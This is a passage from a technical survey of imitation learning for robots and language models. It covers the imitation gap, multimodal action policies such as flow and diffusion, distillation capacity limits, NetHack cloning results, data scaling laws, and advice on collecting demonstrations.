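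The penalties usually helped, though not every difference is statistically significant. With the narrower views, the policy trained with penalties braked hard when another vehicle's road lines came into view. The human drivers had seen them earlier and braked smoothly, so the recordings lack the hard braking that a driver with a narrower view needs.

However, the figures are weaker evidence about the imitation gap than they look, because the penalties also helped when the car observed everything in the recording. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to the remaining difference between the recording and human perception, but the training method could also explain it. The penalty-based part of the training uses the car's own rollouts, so it also teaches the car to cope with the results of its own mistakes, and it directly penalises the two events counted in the table. If the gap were the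 main cause, the benefit should grow as the car's view narrows. With the view restricted to the 4-metre circle, the benefit is larger for staying on the road, but there is none for avoiding collisions.

A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the causes better, because the researchers changed only what the expert could see. In a maze, a learner with a narrow view copied either an expert that always knew where the goal was or an expert with the same narrow view. The learner quickly reached the best possible score when it copied the expert with the narrow view, but never reached it when it copied the expert that knew where the goal was.

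### Remedies with and without a reward

Mixing imitation with a reward raises the question of how much weight to give each. Grislain and colleagues fixed the weights at 1 for imitation and 0.05 for the penalties. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, sets the weight separately for each state. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner observes, and measures the KL divergence from the teacher to this auxiliary copy. The weight on imitation is

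$$w(s)=e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the reward gets the remaining 1 − w. In the middle of the corridor, the teacher is certain and the auxiliary copy is at even odds, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. With α at 4, imitation gets a weight of 1/16 there. Once an end is in view, the copy can match the teacher, and the weight rises towards 1. The learner thus follows the teacher where it can reproduce the teacher's choice and relies on the reward elsewhere.

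In the door task, ADVISOR's average score was 1, the most an agent can get without knowing the order. Imitation alone got −0.59 and reward alone got 0. In a simulated navigation task with a known target position, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of attempts, against 77% for imitation and 79% for reward alone. When the agent had to find a type of object instead, ADVISOR succeeded in 30% of attempts, which was far better than imitation (14%) but no better than reward alone (32%), although it learned faster. Weihs and colleagues worked mainly on navigation, where a program can act as the teacher because it can quickly compute the shortest path. A human operator cannot label millions of states.

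Often nobody can write down a reward, which may be why the engineer chose imitation. For this case, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, propose a method that first infers from the demonstrations which rewards the expert was probably pursuing. Because the expert never explored, the demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for exploring, so the engineer has to estimate it. The agent then trains in a simulator, where it learns when exploring is worth the penalty.

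Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a room with two doors. One hides gold, for a reward of 10, and the other a tiger, for a reward of −100. The expert knows where the tiger is and opens the right door. A naive copy opens either door at random and gets −45 on average, ignoring a small discount for delay. Listening reveals the tiger's position but carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that listens first gets 9. The engineer's estimate of this penalty can be very rough here, because listening beats guessing whenever the penalty is below 55. In a task with smaller differences in reward, a wrong estimate could easily make the agent search too much or too little. The method removes the need to observe rewards, but the engineer still has to supply this estimate, which the demonstrations don't contain.

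### What teleoperation equalises

Teleoperation solves most of the problems caused by differences between the human's and robot's bodies. It records the robot's commands directly, so nobody has to infer them, and every recorded motion is feasible because the robot performed it during the demonstration.

Recording demonstrations on the robot itself does less to remove differences in the senses than differences in the body. An operator who stands beside the robot may see a cup from an angle that the robot's camera doesn't have. She may remember putting a lid behind a box a minute ago, but a policy that receives only the current image lacks that information. She also knows her goal, which the policy's input may not include. If she chooses between two marked spots before each run, a policy without access to her choice can only model it as random. A written instruction in the policy's input removes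 this difference, provided that someone records the instruction with each demonstration.

Delay is easy to overlook. An operator needs perhaps a fifth of a second to react, and in that time a cup on a belt moving at ten centimetres a second travels two centimetres. The recording pairs each command with the image from the moment she gave it, although she was responding to an earlier image. A policy that copies these pairs can learn her delay and then add its own computing time.

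Either the human or the robot may have a sense of touch that the other lacks. Vuorio and colleagues describe a robot that learns to pick fruit by copying people, who squeeze a fruit when they are unsure whether it is ripe and leave it if it is hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so it should turn the fruit to look at the other side, but people who can feel ripeness have little reason to do that. An operator controlling the robot remotely without touch feedback would also have to turn the fruit, so her recordings would show the robot what to do. If the robot does have force sensors, it makes more sense to pass their readings on to the operator. Takahashi and colleagues cite work by Cuan and colleagues in which touch feedback improved the efficiency and quality of data collection for a door-opening task.

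The same reasoning applies to sight. Takahashi and colleagues also mention a system by Wong and colleagues in which the operator steers a mobile robot from a smartphone while watching images from the robot's own camera. An operator who sees only those images has to search whenever the robot would, so the demonstrations include the searching. She will be slower and probably clumsier than if she stood in the room, and she still has the advantage of her memory and her knowledge of the goal. But the policy can copy more of what she does, for the same reason that the maze learner did well with an expert who shared its narrow view. Some AI safety proposals also rely on a demonstrator who adapts to the learner in this way.

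## Too little model capacity

A robot with the same body and senses as its demonstrator can still fail to copy her if its model cannot represent her policy. A model is *misspecified*, and has an approximation error above zero, when no setting of its parameters reproduces her action probabilities. This can happen because the policy's output format is too simple for the choices she makes, because the network is too small, or because she does more computation before each action than the policy can.

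Misspecification matters more in long tasks. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses models that produce a sequence one step at a time, such as policies trained by behaviour cloning with the probability-based penalty. If some setting of the parameters matches the expert, the error guarantee improves with more data and doesn't depend on sequence length; otherwise it gets worse as the sequence gets longer. A mismatch too small to notice in one grasp may therefore matter in a task with hundreds of steps.

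### The average of two good actions

Suppose a box stands between the gripper and the marked spot. The operator passes it on the left (−1) in half the demonstrations and on the right (+1) in the other half, while 0 means driving into the box. If the policy outputs a single number â and training minimises the squared distance, the average penalty is

$$\tfrac12(\hat a+1)^2+\tfrac12(\hat a-1)^2=\hat a^2+1$$

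The penalty is lowest at â = 0, where it is 1, compared with 2 for either of the operator's own routes. A larger network or more demonstrations would only bring the policy closer to 0, because the problem is the output format. Letting the policy output a bell curve of adjustable width doesn't help, since the best-fitting curve is also centred on the box. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which several sets of joint angles put a robot's hand in the same place, but their average may put it somewhere else.

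A *mixture* policy outputs several bell curves with a weight for each. It picks a curve at random according to the weights and samples an action from it. Two narrow curves at −1 and +1 with equal weights reproduce the operator's behaviour. The engineer has to fix the number of curves in advance, and if the demonstrator has more options than the policy has curves, the policy again averages some of them.

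Diffusion and flow policies don't need a fixed number of options. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) describes both as maps from an observation and random noise to an action. A diffusion policy removes the noise step by step, and a flow policy moves the random starting point along learned directions. To train a flow policy by *flow matching*, the version tested by Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) in *Much Ado About Noising*, the engineer takes a demonstrated action *a*, a random number *z* and a time *t* between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

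$$x_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

The network learns to predict the direction *a* − *z* from *x_t*, *t* and the observation. To generate an action, the policy starts at a random *z* and follows the predicted direction in small steps until *t* reaches 1.

The penalty is still a squared distance, so the network still learns an average, but only over the actions that could have led to the point x_t. Suppose *t* is 0.5 and x_t is 0.5. An action of +1 would require *z* to be 0, while an action of −1 would require *z* to be 2, which is much less likely under standard normal noise. The action was therefore +1 with 88% probability, and the predicted direction points to the right. With accurate predictions, starting points above zero end at +1 and those below zero end at −1, so the policy uses each route half the time.

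This works less well if the map from noise to action is very smooth. Starting points just below and just above zero must end on opposite sides of the box, so a continuous map sends some of the points between them into the box. If the box extends from −0.5 to 0.5 and the map stretches distances at most tenfold, a policy that uses both routes equally hits the box in at least about 4% of runs. Datres and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth map cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated options.

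*Latent-variable* policies represent the choice with a random code. During training, an encoder computes this code from the demonstrated action, and a penalty with weight β keeps the codes close to the distribution that the policy samples from when it acts. To distinguish two equally likely routes, the code must carry ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information about the action. Datres and colleagues prove that this information is at most a constant divided by β. If β is too large, the code can't distinguish the routes and the policy goes back to averaging them.

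### Why diffusion and flow policies help in practice

Pan and colleagues tested whether flow policies succeed because they can represent several valid actions, as engineers often claim. On 28 common benchmarks, they compared flow policies with regression policies, which output one action and are trained on squared distance, using the same network architectures for both. Regression did about as well on most tasks and fell clearly behind on only a few that require high precision, such as inserting a part.

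The flow policies also showed little sign of having learned more than one way to do a task. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, Pan and colleagues sampled actions from a position where going left and going right were equally good, and all the samples went to one side. When the robot executed the average of 64 samples instead of a single sample, success fell only from 97% to 95% in Push-T and from 80% to 76% in a tool-hanging task. If the samples had included routes on both sides of an obstacle, their averages would have failed far more often.

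In another test, Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. Flow succeeded 72% of the time and regression 64%, compared with 78% and 58% with the original human demonstrations. Since the gap shrank, variation in the human demonstrations may explain part of flow's advantage, but the gap may also have shrunk because a network's demonstrations are easier for another network to copy.

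Pan and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the combination of noise added during training and an output computed in several steps, each with its own training target. Neither feature helped by itself. A simple two-step policy with both features essentially matched flow, although it doesn't learn a distribution of actions. They suggest that the combination keeps the policy's actions plausible in unfamiliar states.

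Datres and colleagues also found that standard simulation benchmarks offer few real choices between valid actions, and that regression remained competitive on them. Their experiments with artificial navigation tasks and a physical robot, both designed to offer several valid actions, supported their account of how policies lose some of those actions. Results on the standard benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about tasks such as driving, in which the demonstrator regularly chooses between different routes. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy could produce both left and right turns from similar views, but was inconsistent in complex city traffic when it had no planned route.

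A policy that can represent several options may still learn only one. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) finds that trained diffusion policies often settle on a single option for each observation, and attributes this to how engineers build the training datasets. One route is enough to get past the box, but the lost variety matters if a later step samples many actions and chooses the best.

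### Students that are too small for their teacher

Nobody knows how large a network would have to be to represent a human operator, so it is hard to show that a particular robot's network is too small. *Distillation* allows a more controlled test because the demonstrator is also a network, called the *teacher*. A second network, the *student*, learns to match the teacher's output probabilities.

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained an 18-layer image classifier to copy teachers with 18, 34 and 50 layers. Larger teachers had lower error rates (30.2%, 26.7% and 23.9%), but their students had slightly higher ones (30.6%, 30.8% and 31.0%). The same 18-layer network trained without a teacher had an error rate of 30.2%, lower than all three students. On a smaller set of images, another student disagreed with its smallest teacher on 4.1% of test images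 and with its largest on 4.8%. Cho and Hariharan conclude that small students lack the capacity to mimic large teachers. Training a medium-sized network to copy the large teacher, and then the student to copy that network, did not help, but stopping the teacher's training early did.

Their results don't all fit this explanation. If the student had too little capacity, a large teacher should be harder to copy than a small one even on the training images. For one of their students, disagreement on those images was 1.7% with both the smallest and the largest teacher, although it rose on the test images. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. Large teachers give all the wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, so the student learns less about which classes resemble each other.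 Large and small teachers rank the wrong answers in a similar order, and exaggerating the differences between their probabilities made large teachers useful again. At least part of the problem therefore seems to come from the form of the teacher's output rather than the student's size.

The effect also occurs in language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, a student of fixed size improved at first but eventually got worse. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose throughout, so the student copied the teacher less accurately even while its own predictions were improving. Teachers of different sizes had the same effect if they predicted text equally well. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap both to what the student can represent and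 to how well training can optimise it, so a student with enough capacity may still fall short.

These results support Christiano's worry about copying an amplified agent, and suggest that improving the demonstrator may at some point make the student worse.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, analyse mathematically what happens when the teacher may lie outside the student's class Π, the set of policies the student can represent. Let L(π) be the KL divergence between whole runs by the student and whole runs by the teacher, averaged over the student's runs, and let L\* be its lowest value for any policy in Π. With T training runs, the guarantee has the form

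$$L(\hat\pi)\le C_{\text{app}}\,L^*+C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The second term shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the first doesn't. The factor C_app can also be well above 1, especially if a student's errors are concentrated in a few very bad runs. More data therefore guarantees a result within some multiple of the best possible student's error, which may be far from the best student itself.

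Some common training methods can do much worse than this guarantee. Suppose there are only two students to choose from. The good one would fail badly at the edge of the table but almost never goes there, while the bad one goes there all the time. If training starts with the bad student, the rollouts are full of edge states, where the good student looks worse. A method that compares the students on these rollouts will keep the bad one however long it runs. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen with a class of methods modelled on DAgger, and correct it by giving less weight to states that a student would rarely reach. Their example is an artificial worst case and doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But it does make the operator's labels in the policy's own states a less reliable remedy when the network is too small.

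A student can also fail because its teacher lacks information that the task requires. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) separates this from limited capacity by tracking both the student's error against the teacher and its error on the true task. In their mathematical model, removing more of the relevant information from the teacher raises the student's error on the task but doesn't change its error against the teacher. If a student matches its teacher closely and still does badly on the task, a larger student won't help.

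### Demonstrators that compute for longer

A typical policy network does the same fixed amount of calculation for every action. A person, by contrast, can study a crowded table for several seconds before reaching for a cup, and a motion-planning program may test thousands of paths before it sends the first command. To copy either one, the network has to estimate the result of a long search without carrying it out.

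A demonstrator of this kind can be hard to copy. One example is AutoAscend, the best program in a 2021 competition for NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game with randomly generated levels. AutoAscend uses hand-written rules to switch between eleven strategies, including fighting, exploring and finding safe food, and it keeps extensive records of what has happened. Unlike a network, it can do more calculation for some decisions than for others.

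In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained networks on about 110,000 of AutoAscend's games. The table shows average scores in new games across all 13 character roles, after 48 hours of training on one graphics processor. An LSTM is a recurrent network, and the transformer-LSTM adds a transformer that processes the last 64 steps.

| Network | Cloning alone | Cloning plus reinforcement learning |
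|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 931 | 1,551 |
| Transformer-LSTM | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| Transformer-LSTM with strategy labels | 1,151 | 1,346 |

The best clone reached about 15% of AutoAscend's score of 8,556, or 18% with reinforcement learning added. The strategy labels record which of the eleven strategies produced each action, and the network learns to predict the strategy first and then the action. The labels raised the LSTM's score by about 40%, whereas a larger output stage without them did not help. The LSTM was apparently limited more by not predicting the strategy first than by having too few parameters.

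The labels lowered the transformer-LSTM's score when it learned by cloning alone. Piterbarg and colleagues explain that the LSTMs underfitted the recordings and the transformers overfitted them. Enlarging the transformer-LSTM from 51 to 99 million parameters also lowered its score. Using more games helped less and less, with scores levelling off at about 1,000, and the researchers concluded that scale alone would not close the gap.

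*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) extended the recordings from about 3 billion steps to 55 billion and chose the network size to suit the amount of data. Its best clone scored 7,784, compared with 1,058 to 4,504 for earlier clones and an average of 17,274 for AutoAscend. These scores are all for one role, the human monk, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The networks that Tuyls and colleagues predicted would score highest had only 32 and 45 million parameters, so the improvement over earlier clones probably came more from data and training than from network size.

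The scaling law from Tuyls and colleagues still predicts that NetHack clones will level off well below AutoAscend. In seven of eight Atari games, which require little memory, clones reached the expert's score. In NetHack, predictions of AutoAscend's actions kept improving as the network received more history, up to about 4,096 steps. They also improved when the network received the list of items the player was carrying, which AutoAscend uses and earlier clones had lacked. Too little memory and missing information may therefore explain part of the shortfall. Reinforcement learning helped here too, and the best score Tuyls and colleagues list for a clone trained further with it is 10,588.

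Neither study isolates the effect of computation per decision. Both date from 2023 and used networks of at most 200 million parameters, tiny compared with current language models, so they don't show how well a much larger model could copy AutoAscend. The benefit of the strategy labels suggests that it would help to record the demonstrator's intermediate steps and train the network to produce those as well. Language-model developers now do this on a large scale.

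### Language models trained on a stronger model's answers

In 2023, many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Human raters judged their answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and ability, the models did hardly better than before this training, except on tasks that ChatGPT's answers covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style without most of its ability, and starting from a stronger model helped more than training on more answers.

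A final answer contains little of the computation behind it, so later developers also trained students on reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its steps before answering. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examines a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Training on the traces extended the range of problems the student could solve, as measured by coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. The paper concludes that the student had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. Reinforcement learning without a teacher seemed limited to what the original model could already do.

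This student was smaller than the largest copies of 2023, so a bigger network can't explain why it learned more. The traces divide a long computation into steps each short enough for the student to copy, much like AutoAscend's strategy labels. The comparison with the 2023 copies is loose because the newer student started from a model already specialised in mathematics. Mathematical problems also depend more on method than on stored facts, which a student can hardly learn from copied answers that don't contain them.

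Traces can still be too difficult for a small student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers. They learned more from a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still treats this as an exception to the idea that a stronger teacher is always better, and notes that a strong teacher's traces may be too long, too complex or too different in style for a small student. A developer who can't use a larger student may therefore do better with a weaker teacher that produces shorter traces.

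## Too few or too narrow demonstrations

A network with enough capacity can still copy its demonstrator badly if it has too few demonstrations, or if they lack variety or consistency. *Variety* is the range of objects, places and starting positions in the demonstrations. *Consistency* is how similarly the operators act when the situation looks the same to the policy. A thousand recordings of one cup on one table may be consistent, but a policy trained on them may fail with a second cup. A program can play NetHack for billions of steps with little human effort, but every robot demonstration takes a person's time, so it matters which of these problems a dataset has.

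### Actions missing from the recordings

Suppose the operator grips the cup by its base 1% of the time. The chance that 100 independent samples contain no such grip is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It takes about 300 samples to bring that chance below 5%. A demonstration with 500 steps counts as only one sample here, because the operator chooses a grip once per run. Even a large dataset may contain only a few samples from an unusual situation, such as a cup lying on its side.

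Behaviour cloning treats an action that is missing from the recordings as one the demonstrator never takes. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, analyse the simplest case, with a finite list of states and actions. The best fit to the recordings then copies the recorded proportions:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

Here n(s) is the number of times state *s* occurs in the recordings, and n(s,a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action *a* there. If n(s,a) is zero, the policy gives *a* zero probability in *s*. This policy has the lowest possible average penalty on the recordings, but if the demonstrator sometimes takes *a* in *s*, the KL divergence from demonstrator to policy is infinite. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, but its probability for the action can be so low that it almost never takes it.

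This may not matter much if the engineer uses the clone as it is. It matters more if she wants to improve the clone with reinforcement learning, which usually runs the policy and makes the actions that led to reward more likely. An action the policy never tries can't become more likely this way. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, the clone lacks a necessary action at least half the time, and no number of rollouts can correct this.

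Occasional random actions could let the policy try an action missing from the demonstrations, but they also disturb it where the recordings already show clearly what to do. To keep performance close to the cloned policy's, the engineer has to make random actions so rare that the policy hardly ever tries the missing one.

The proposed correction adds randomness only where the recordings leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. It starts by treating all possible demonstrators as equally likely, weights each by how well it explains the recordings, and averages their action probabilities. With A available actions, this *posterior* policy is

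$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

Suppose there are five possible grips, and the demonstrator takes the handle in eight of ten recordings and the rim in two. The posterior policy takes the handle with 60% probability, the rim with 20%, and each unseen grip with 6.7%. After 100 recordings in the same proportions, the probability of each unseen grip falls to just under 1%. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small share of this policy into the clone. They prove that the mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and covers the demonstrator's actions almost as well as any method with that guarantee can.

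Robot commands are continuous, so this kind of counting doesn't work for them. The researchers instead train an ensemble of networks, each on a random resampling of the demonstrations, and measure how much the networks disagree in each state. They then train the policy, adding more noise to the demonstrated actions in states where the networks disagree more.

They tested the method on a real arm with ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. A second network then learned from 100 practice rollouts to pick the best of several actions sampled from the policy. The ordinary clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 attempts, and the posterior version from 7 to 13. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but simulations showed the same pattern. Across 16 kitchen tasks, 2,000 practice rollouts raised the ordinary clone's success rate from 22% to 36% and the posterior version's from 24% to 63%. A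 version with equal noise in every state reached 48%.

However, the benefit may come from having a wider range of actions to choose from at the end, rather than from better practice. In a simulated lifting task, the researchers varied which policy collected the practice rollouts and which supplied the actions for the final choice. With the ordinary clone in both roles, success was 68%. Using the posterior policy only for the final choice raised it to 83%, while using it only for practice lowered it to 29%.

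If a rare but useful grip is missing from the recordings, the correction gives it the same additional probability as something the operator would never do, such as pushing the cup off the table. Distinguishing the two requires a reward.

### How much variety helps

The most detailed evidence on variety comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real arm. In one of the two main tasks, the arm picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and puts it on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

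For each task, the researchers varied the objects in a single environment, then the environments with a single object, then both together, giving each environment its own object. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each of 32 objects, environments or object-environment pairs, and trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32. They also trained on fractions of the demonstrations, down to one in 32. They tested the policies only on objects or in environments that were not in the training data. Testers scored each step of the task without knowing which policy was running, and the researchers scaled the total so that a perfect run scores 1.

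Let Y be the gap between a policy's score and 1, and X the number of objects, environments or pairs. The results roughly followed a power law,

$$Y=\beta X^{\alpha}$$

with α negative, so that every doubling of X removes the same share of the remaining gap. In fits to the six sets of published scores, that share ranges from 28% to 44%. The table shows the mouse task with environments and objects varied together.

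| Environment–object pairs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Gap on the fitted line | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

The researchers extend this line to predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs, 37 times the largest number they tested. They left the prediction for others to check. It rests on six points, and the line doesn't fit them well. At one pair it gives a gap of 1.26, although the gap can't exceed 1. The measured gap also shrinks faster as pairs are added, and a line through the last three points alone reaches 0.99 at about 175 pairs. If some errors remain however varied the data, the true number could also be higher than 1,191, or 0.99 could be out of reach. The researchers acknowledge that such errors exist, but consider six points too few to estimate them. The study is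 good evidence that variety helps a great deal between 1 and 32 pairs, but it doesn't reliably show what happens beyond that.

Scores showed no clear power-law relationship with the number of demonstrations in the same settings. With 16 environments and four objects in each, scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations and were no higher at 6,400. The effect of variety is clearest when the total number of demonstrations stays the same. In the mouse task, about 890 demonstrations from 8 environment-object pairs gave a score of 0.56, while about the same number spread over 32 pairs gave 0.87. For tasks of similar difficulty, the researchers recommend one object per environment and 50 demonstrations of each pair. With this approach, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The policies succeeded in 88% and 90% of attempts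 in eight new environments.

These modest amounts were enough only because the policy's vision network had already learned from a large collection of images. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the bottle demonstrations, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

Later studies mostly agree that variety helps. In simulated cup stacking, *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found that success levelled off as demonstrations were added in a fixed set of scenes. With the total fixed at 1,000 demonstrations, success in new scenes kept rising as the number of training scenes grew from 10 to 1,000. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tested 76 policies in 480 trials each and found that training on more objects also helped, although a power law fit the results only approximately over the range from 1 to 16 objects. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) adds that coping with new settings and acting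 precisely are largely separate abilities, so a policy that works in any kitchen may still be too imprecise to insert a plug.

### Larger datasets and company claims

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the robot company AgiBot and several universities, compared policies pretrained on three equally large samples of AgiBot's recordings and then trained further on four test tasks. The average score was 0.33 after pretraining on a sample from few settings and 0.36 after pretraining on only the most relevant tasks. It was 0.46 after pretraining on a sample from all tasks, although that sample contained fewer examples of the skills the test required.

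They also fitted a power law to the amount of pretraining data. The score was 0.28 without pretraining and 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58 with 100,000, 250,000 and a million demonstrations. The correlation on logarithmic scales was −0.99, but the fit has only four points, and one uses a substitute value. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers placed the policy without pretraining at its number of fine-tuning demonstrations. The fitted exponent is −0.08, so halving the gap would take several thousand times more data. The 2024 study found much steeper exponents, but it counted new objects and environments for a single task, so the exponents can't be compared directly.

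The other large claims come from companies reporting on their own products. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes pretraining on 270,000 hours of recordings and reports that the error in predicting the next action follows a power law. In April 2026, the company claimed that its next model averaged 99% success on selected tasks, compared with 64% for the earlier one. The new model was trained on over half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people, plus about an hour of robot data per task. But its training also used new methods, including reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

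Xiaomi (2026) collected 100,000 hours of data with hand-held grippers and reports that action error fell steadily as data and model size grew. Success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75% with more data, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*. The test of data size covered only 2,500 to 20,000 hours, according to a Chinese press report, 三北's *小米扔深水炸弹* (2026). Dyna Robotics (2026) claims in a press release that performance improves without a plateau with up to a million hours of human video.

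Together these claims make it plausible that more data keeps helping far beyond the amount a university could collect. But the smoothest curves from both Generalist AI and Xiaomi are for action error, which can fall without a matching rise in success. Generalist AI also found that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

### Operators who act differently

A policy benefits from demonstrations of varied situations, but its target is often harder to predict when people respond differently to the same situation. Suppose two operators reach for the cup along the same path, and in the next half-second one moves 10 cm and the other 4 cm. A policy trained to minimize squared distance predicts 7 cm, and its average penalty can't fall below 9 cm² however many recordings it has. More recordings only make its estimate of the average more precise, and the improvement is slow because the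 typical error of an average is the spread divided by the square root of the number of samples. Twice the spread therefore requires four times the demonstrations for the same precision.

Shi and colleagues treat differences in speed as noise but differences in route as strategies worth keeping. They trained a network to predict the usual speed for each observation and re-timed the recorded actions to match it. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. They let the speed vary between movements because some tasks require pauses, such as holding a bottle still while it pours.

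Some pauses in a demonstration are only hesitation, and a single image doesn't show how long a pause has lasted. If an operator waits 50 steps before reaching, the recorded action is "hold still" in about 49 of them. A policy that receives single images and always takes the most likely action then never moves, which may explain why the arm never left its rest pose in some of the rollouts in Cowling's study.

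Mistakes also have a large effect in small datasets. With ten demonstrations, one fumbled grasp is a tenth of the policy's grasping examples. But deleting every fumble also removes the recoveries, which show the policy what to do after a mistake.

*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) compared 40 human demonstrations with 40 scripted ones on a benchmark for a two-armed robot. The script always closed the gripper at the same step, while the humans' timing had a spread of 0.62 seconds. The tested method blends actions from similar moments in the recordings. With human demonstrations, it took 37 to 72 steps to close the gripper, compared with 13 in the demonstrations. Choosing the method's settings by offline error lowered performance by 5.1 percentage points with human data and 1.6 with scripted data. But the drop was largest, at 8.5 to 13.2 points, with computer-generated demonstrations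 whose timing varied less than the humans', so variation in timing can't be the whole explanation. The design choices that mattered with human data mattered little with scripted data, or had the opposite effect. A method developed on scripted demonstrations may therefore need retuning for human ones.

More consistent demonstrations don't help every kind of policy. When Pan and colleagues tested demonstrations from an unvarying policy, regression policies improved but flow policies got worse.

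Operators also have to act consistently given what the policy observes. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) relates this to the imitation gap, since an operator who relies on cues missing from the policy's input can appear inconsistent given that input alone.

*TacMind* (2026) advises operators to use the same strategy every time, move smoothly and avoid unnecessary detours. The 2024 scaling study likewise recommends standard movements and completion times, but random starting positions for the gripper. The recordings then cover many situations, with a predictable response in each. But if every operator has to use the handle, the recordings contain no rim grips for the policy to copy when the handle is out of reach. The policy may match the recordings more closely without being any closer to how people naturally handle cups.

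### Deciding what to collect next

An easy first check is to retrain the policy on half the demonstrations from each setting. If it does about as well, more demonstrations of the same kind will probably add little, and the engineer should collect demonstrations in new settings. If it does clearly worse, more of the same kind may still help.

Demonstrations can vary in many ways, including lighting, table height and cup shape, and an engineer can't collect more data for all of them. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) proposes estimating a curve for each factor that predicts how performance in the target setting would change with more demonstrations varying that factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 more demonstrations under different lighting would reduce failures from 30% to 27%, while 100 at different table heights would reduce them to 18%. The engineer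 should then vary the table height. Because each new demonstration in this method varies only one factor, the curves may miss problems that arise only when factors combine, such as a high table in dim light.

A policy's failures also suggest which demonstrations to add. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, failures occurred mostly at first contact, such as a missed grasp, and corresponded closely to gaps in the demonstrations. In such a case, twenty recordings of the grasp from new angles may help more than twenty of the whole task from a familiar position. If the policy fails in states that only its own mistakes lead to, it needs corrections recorded in those states. Undirected play can add variety when nobody knows in advance which situations matter.

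Engineers need to look for rare actions deliberately. If an operator uses a certain grip in 1% of demonstrations, an engineer who waits for it will need 100 demonstrations on average to record it once. If she uses that grip only when the cup's handle faces the wall, the engineer can turn the cup that way before each recording. The policy still learns her normal behavior, because it learns which action goes with each situation and she chooses the action freely. But if the engineer asked her to use the grip when the handle faced another way, the policy would learn to use it more often than she does.

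If the operators do the task differently, more demonstrations from them will repeat the differences. To check for this, the engineer can train one policy on each operator's demonstrations and another on a mixed set of the same size, then compare the held-out errors. If the single-operator policies predict their own operator's actions much better than the mixed policy does, the remedy is to have the operators agree on a procedure or to give the policy an input that identifies the operator.

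## Training that settles on the wrong solution

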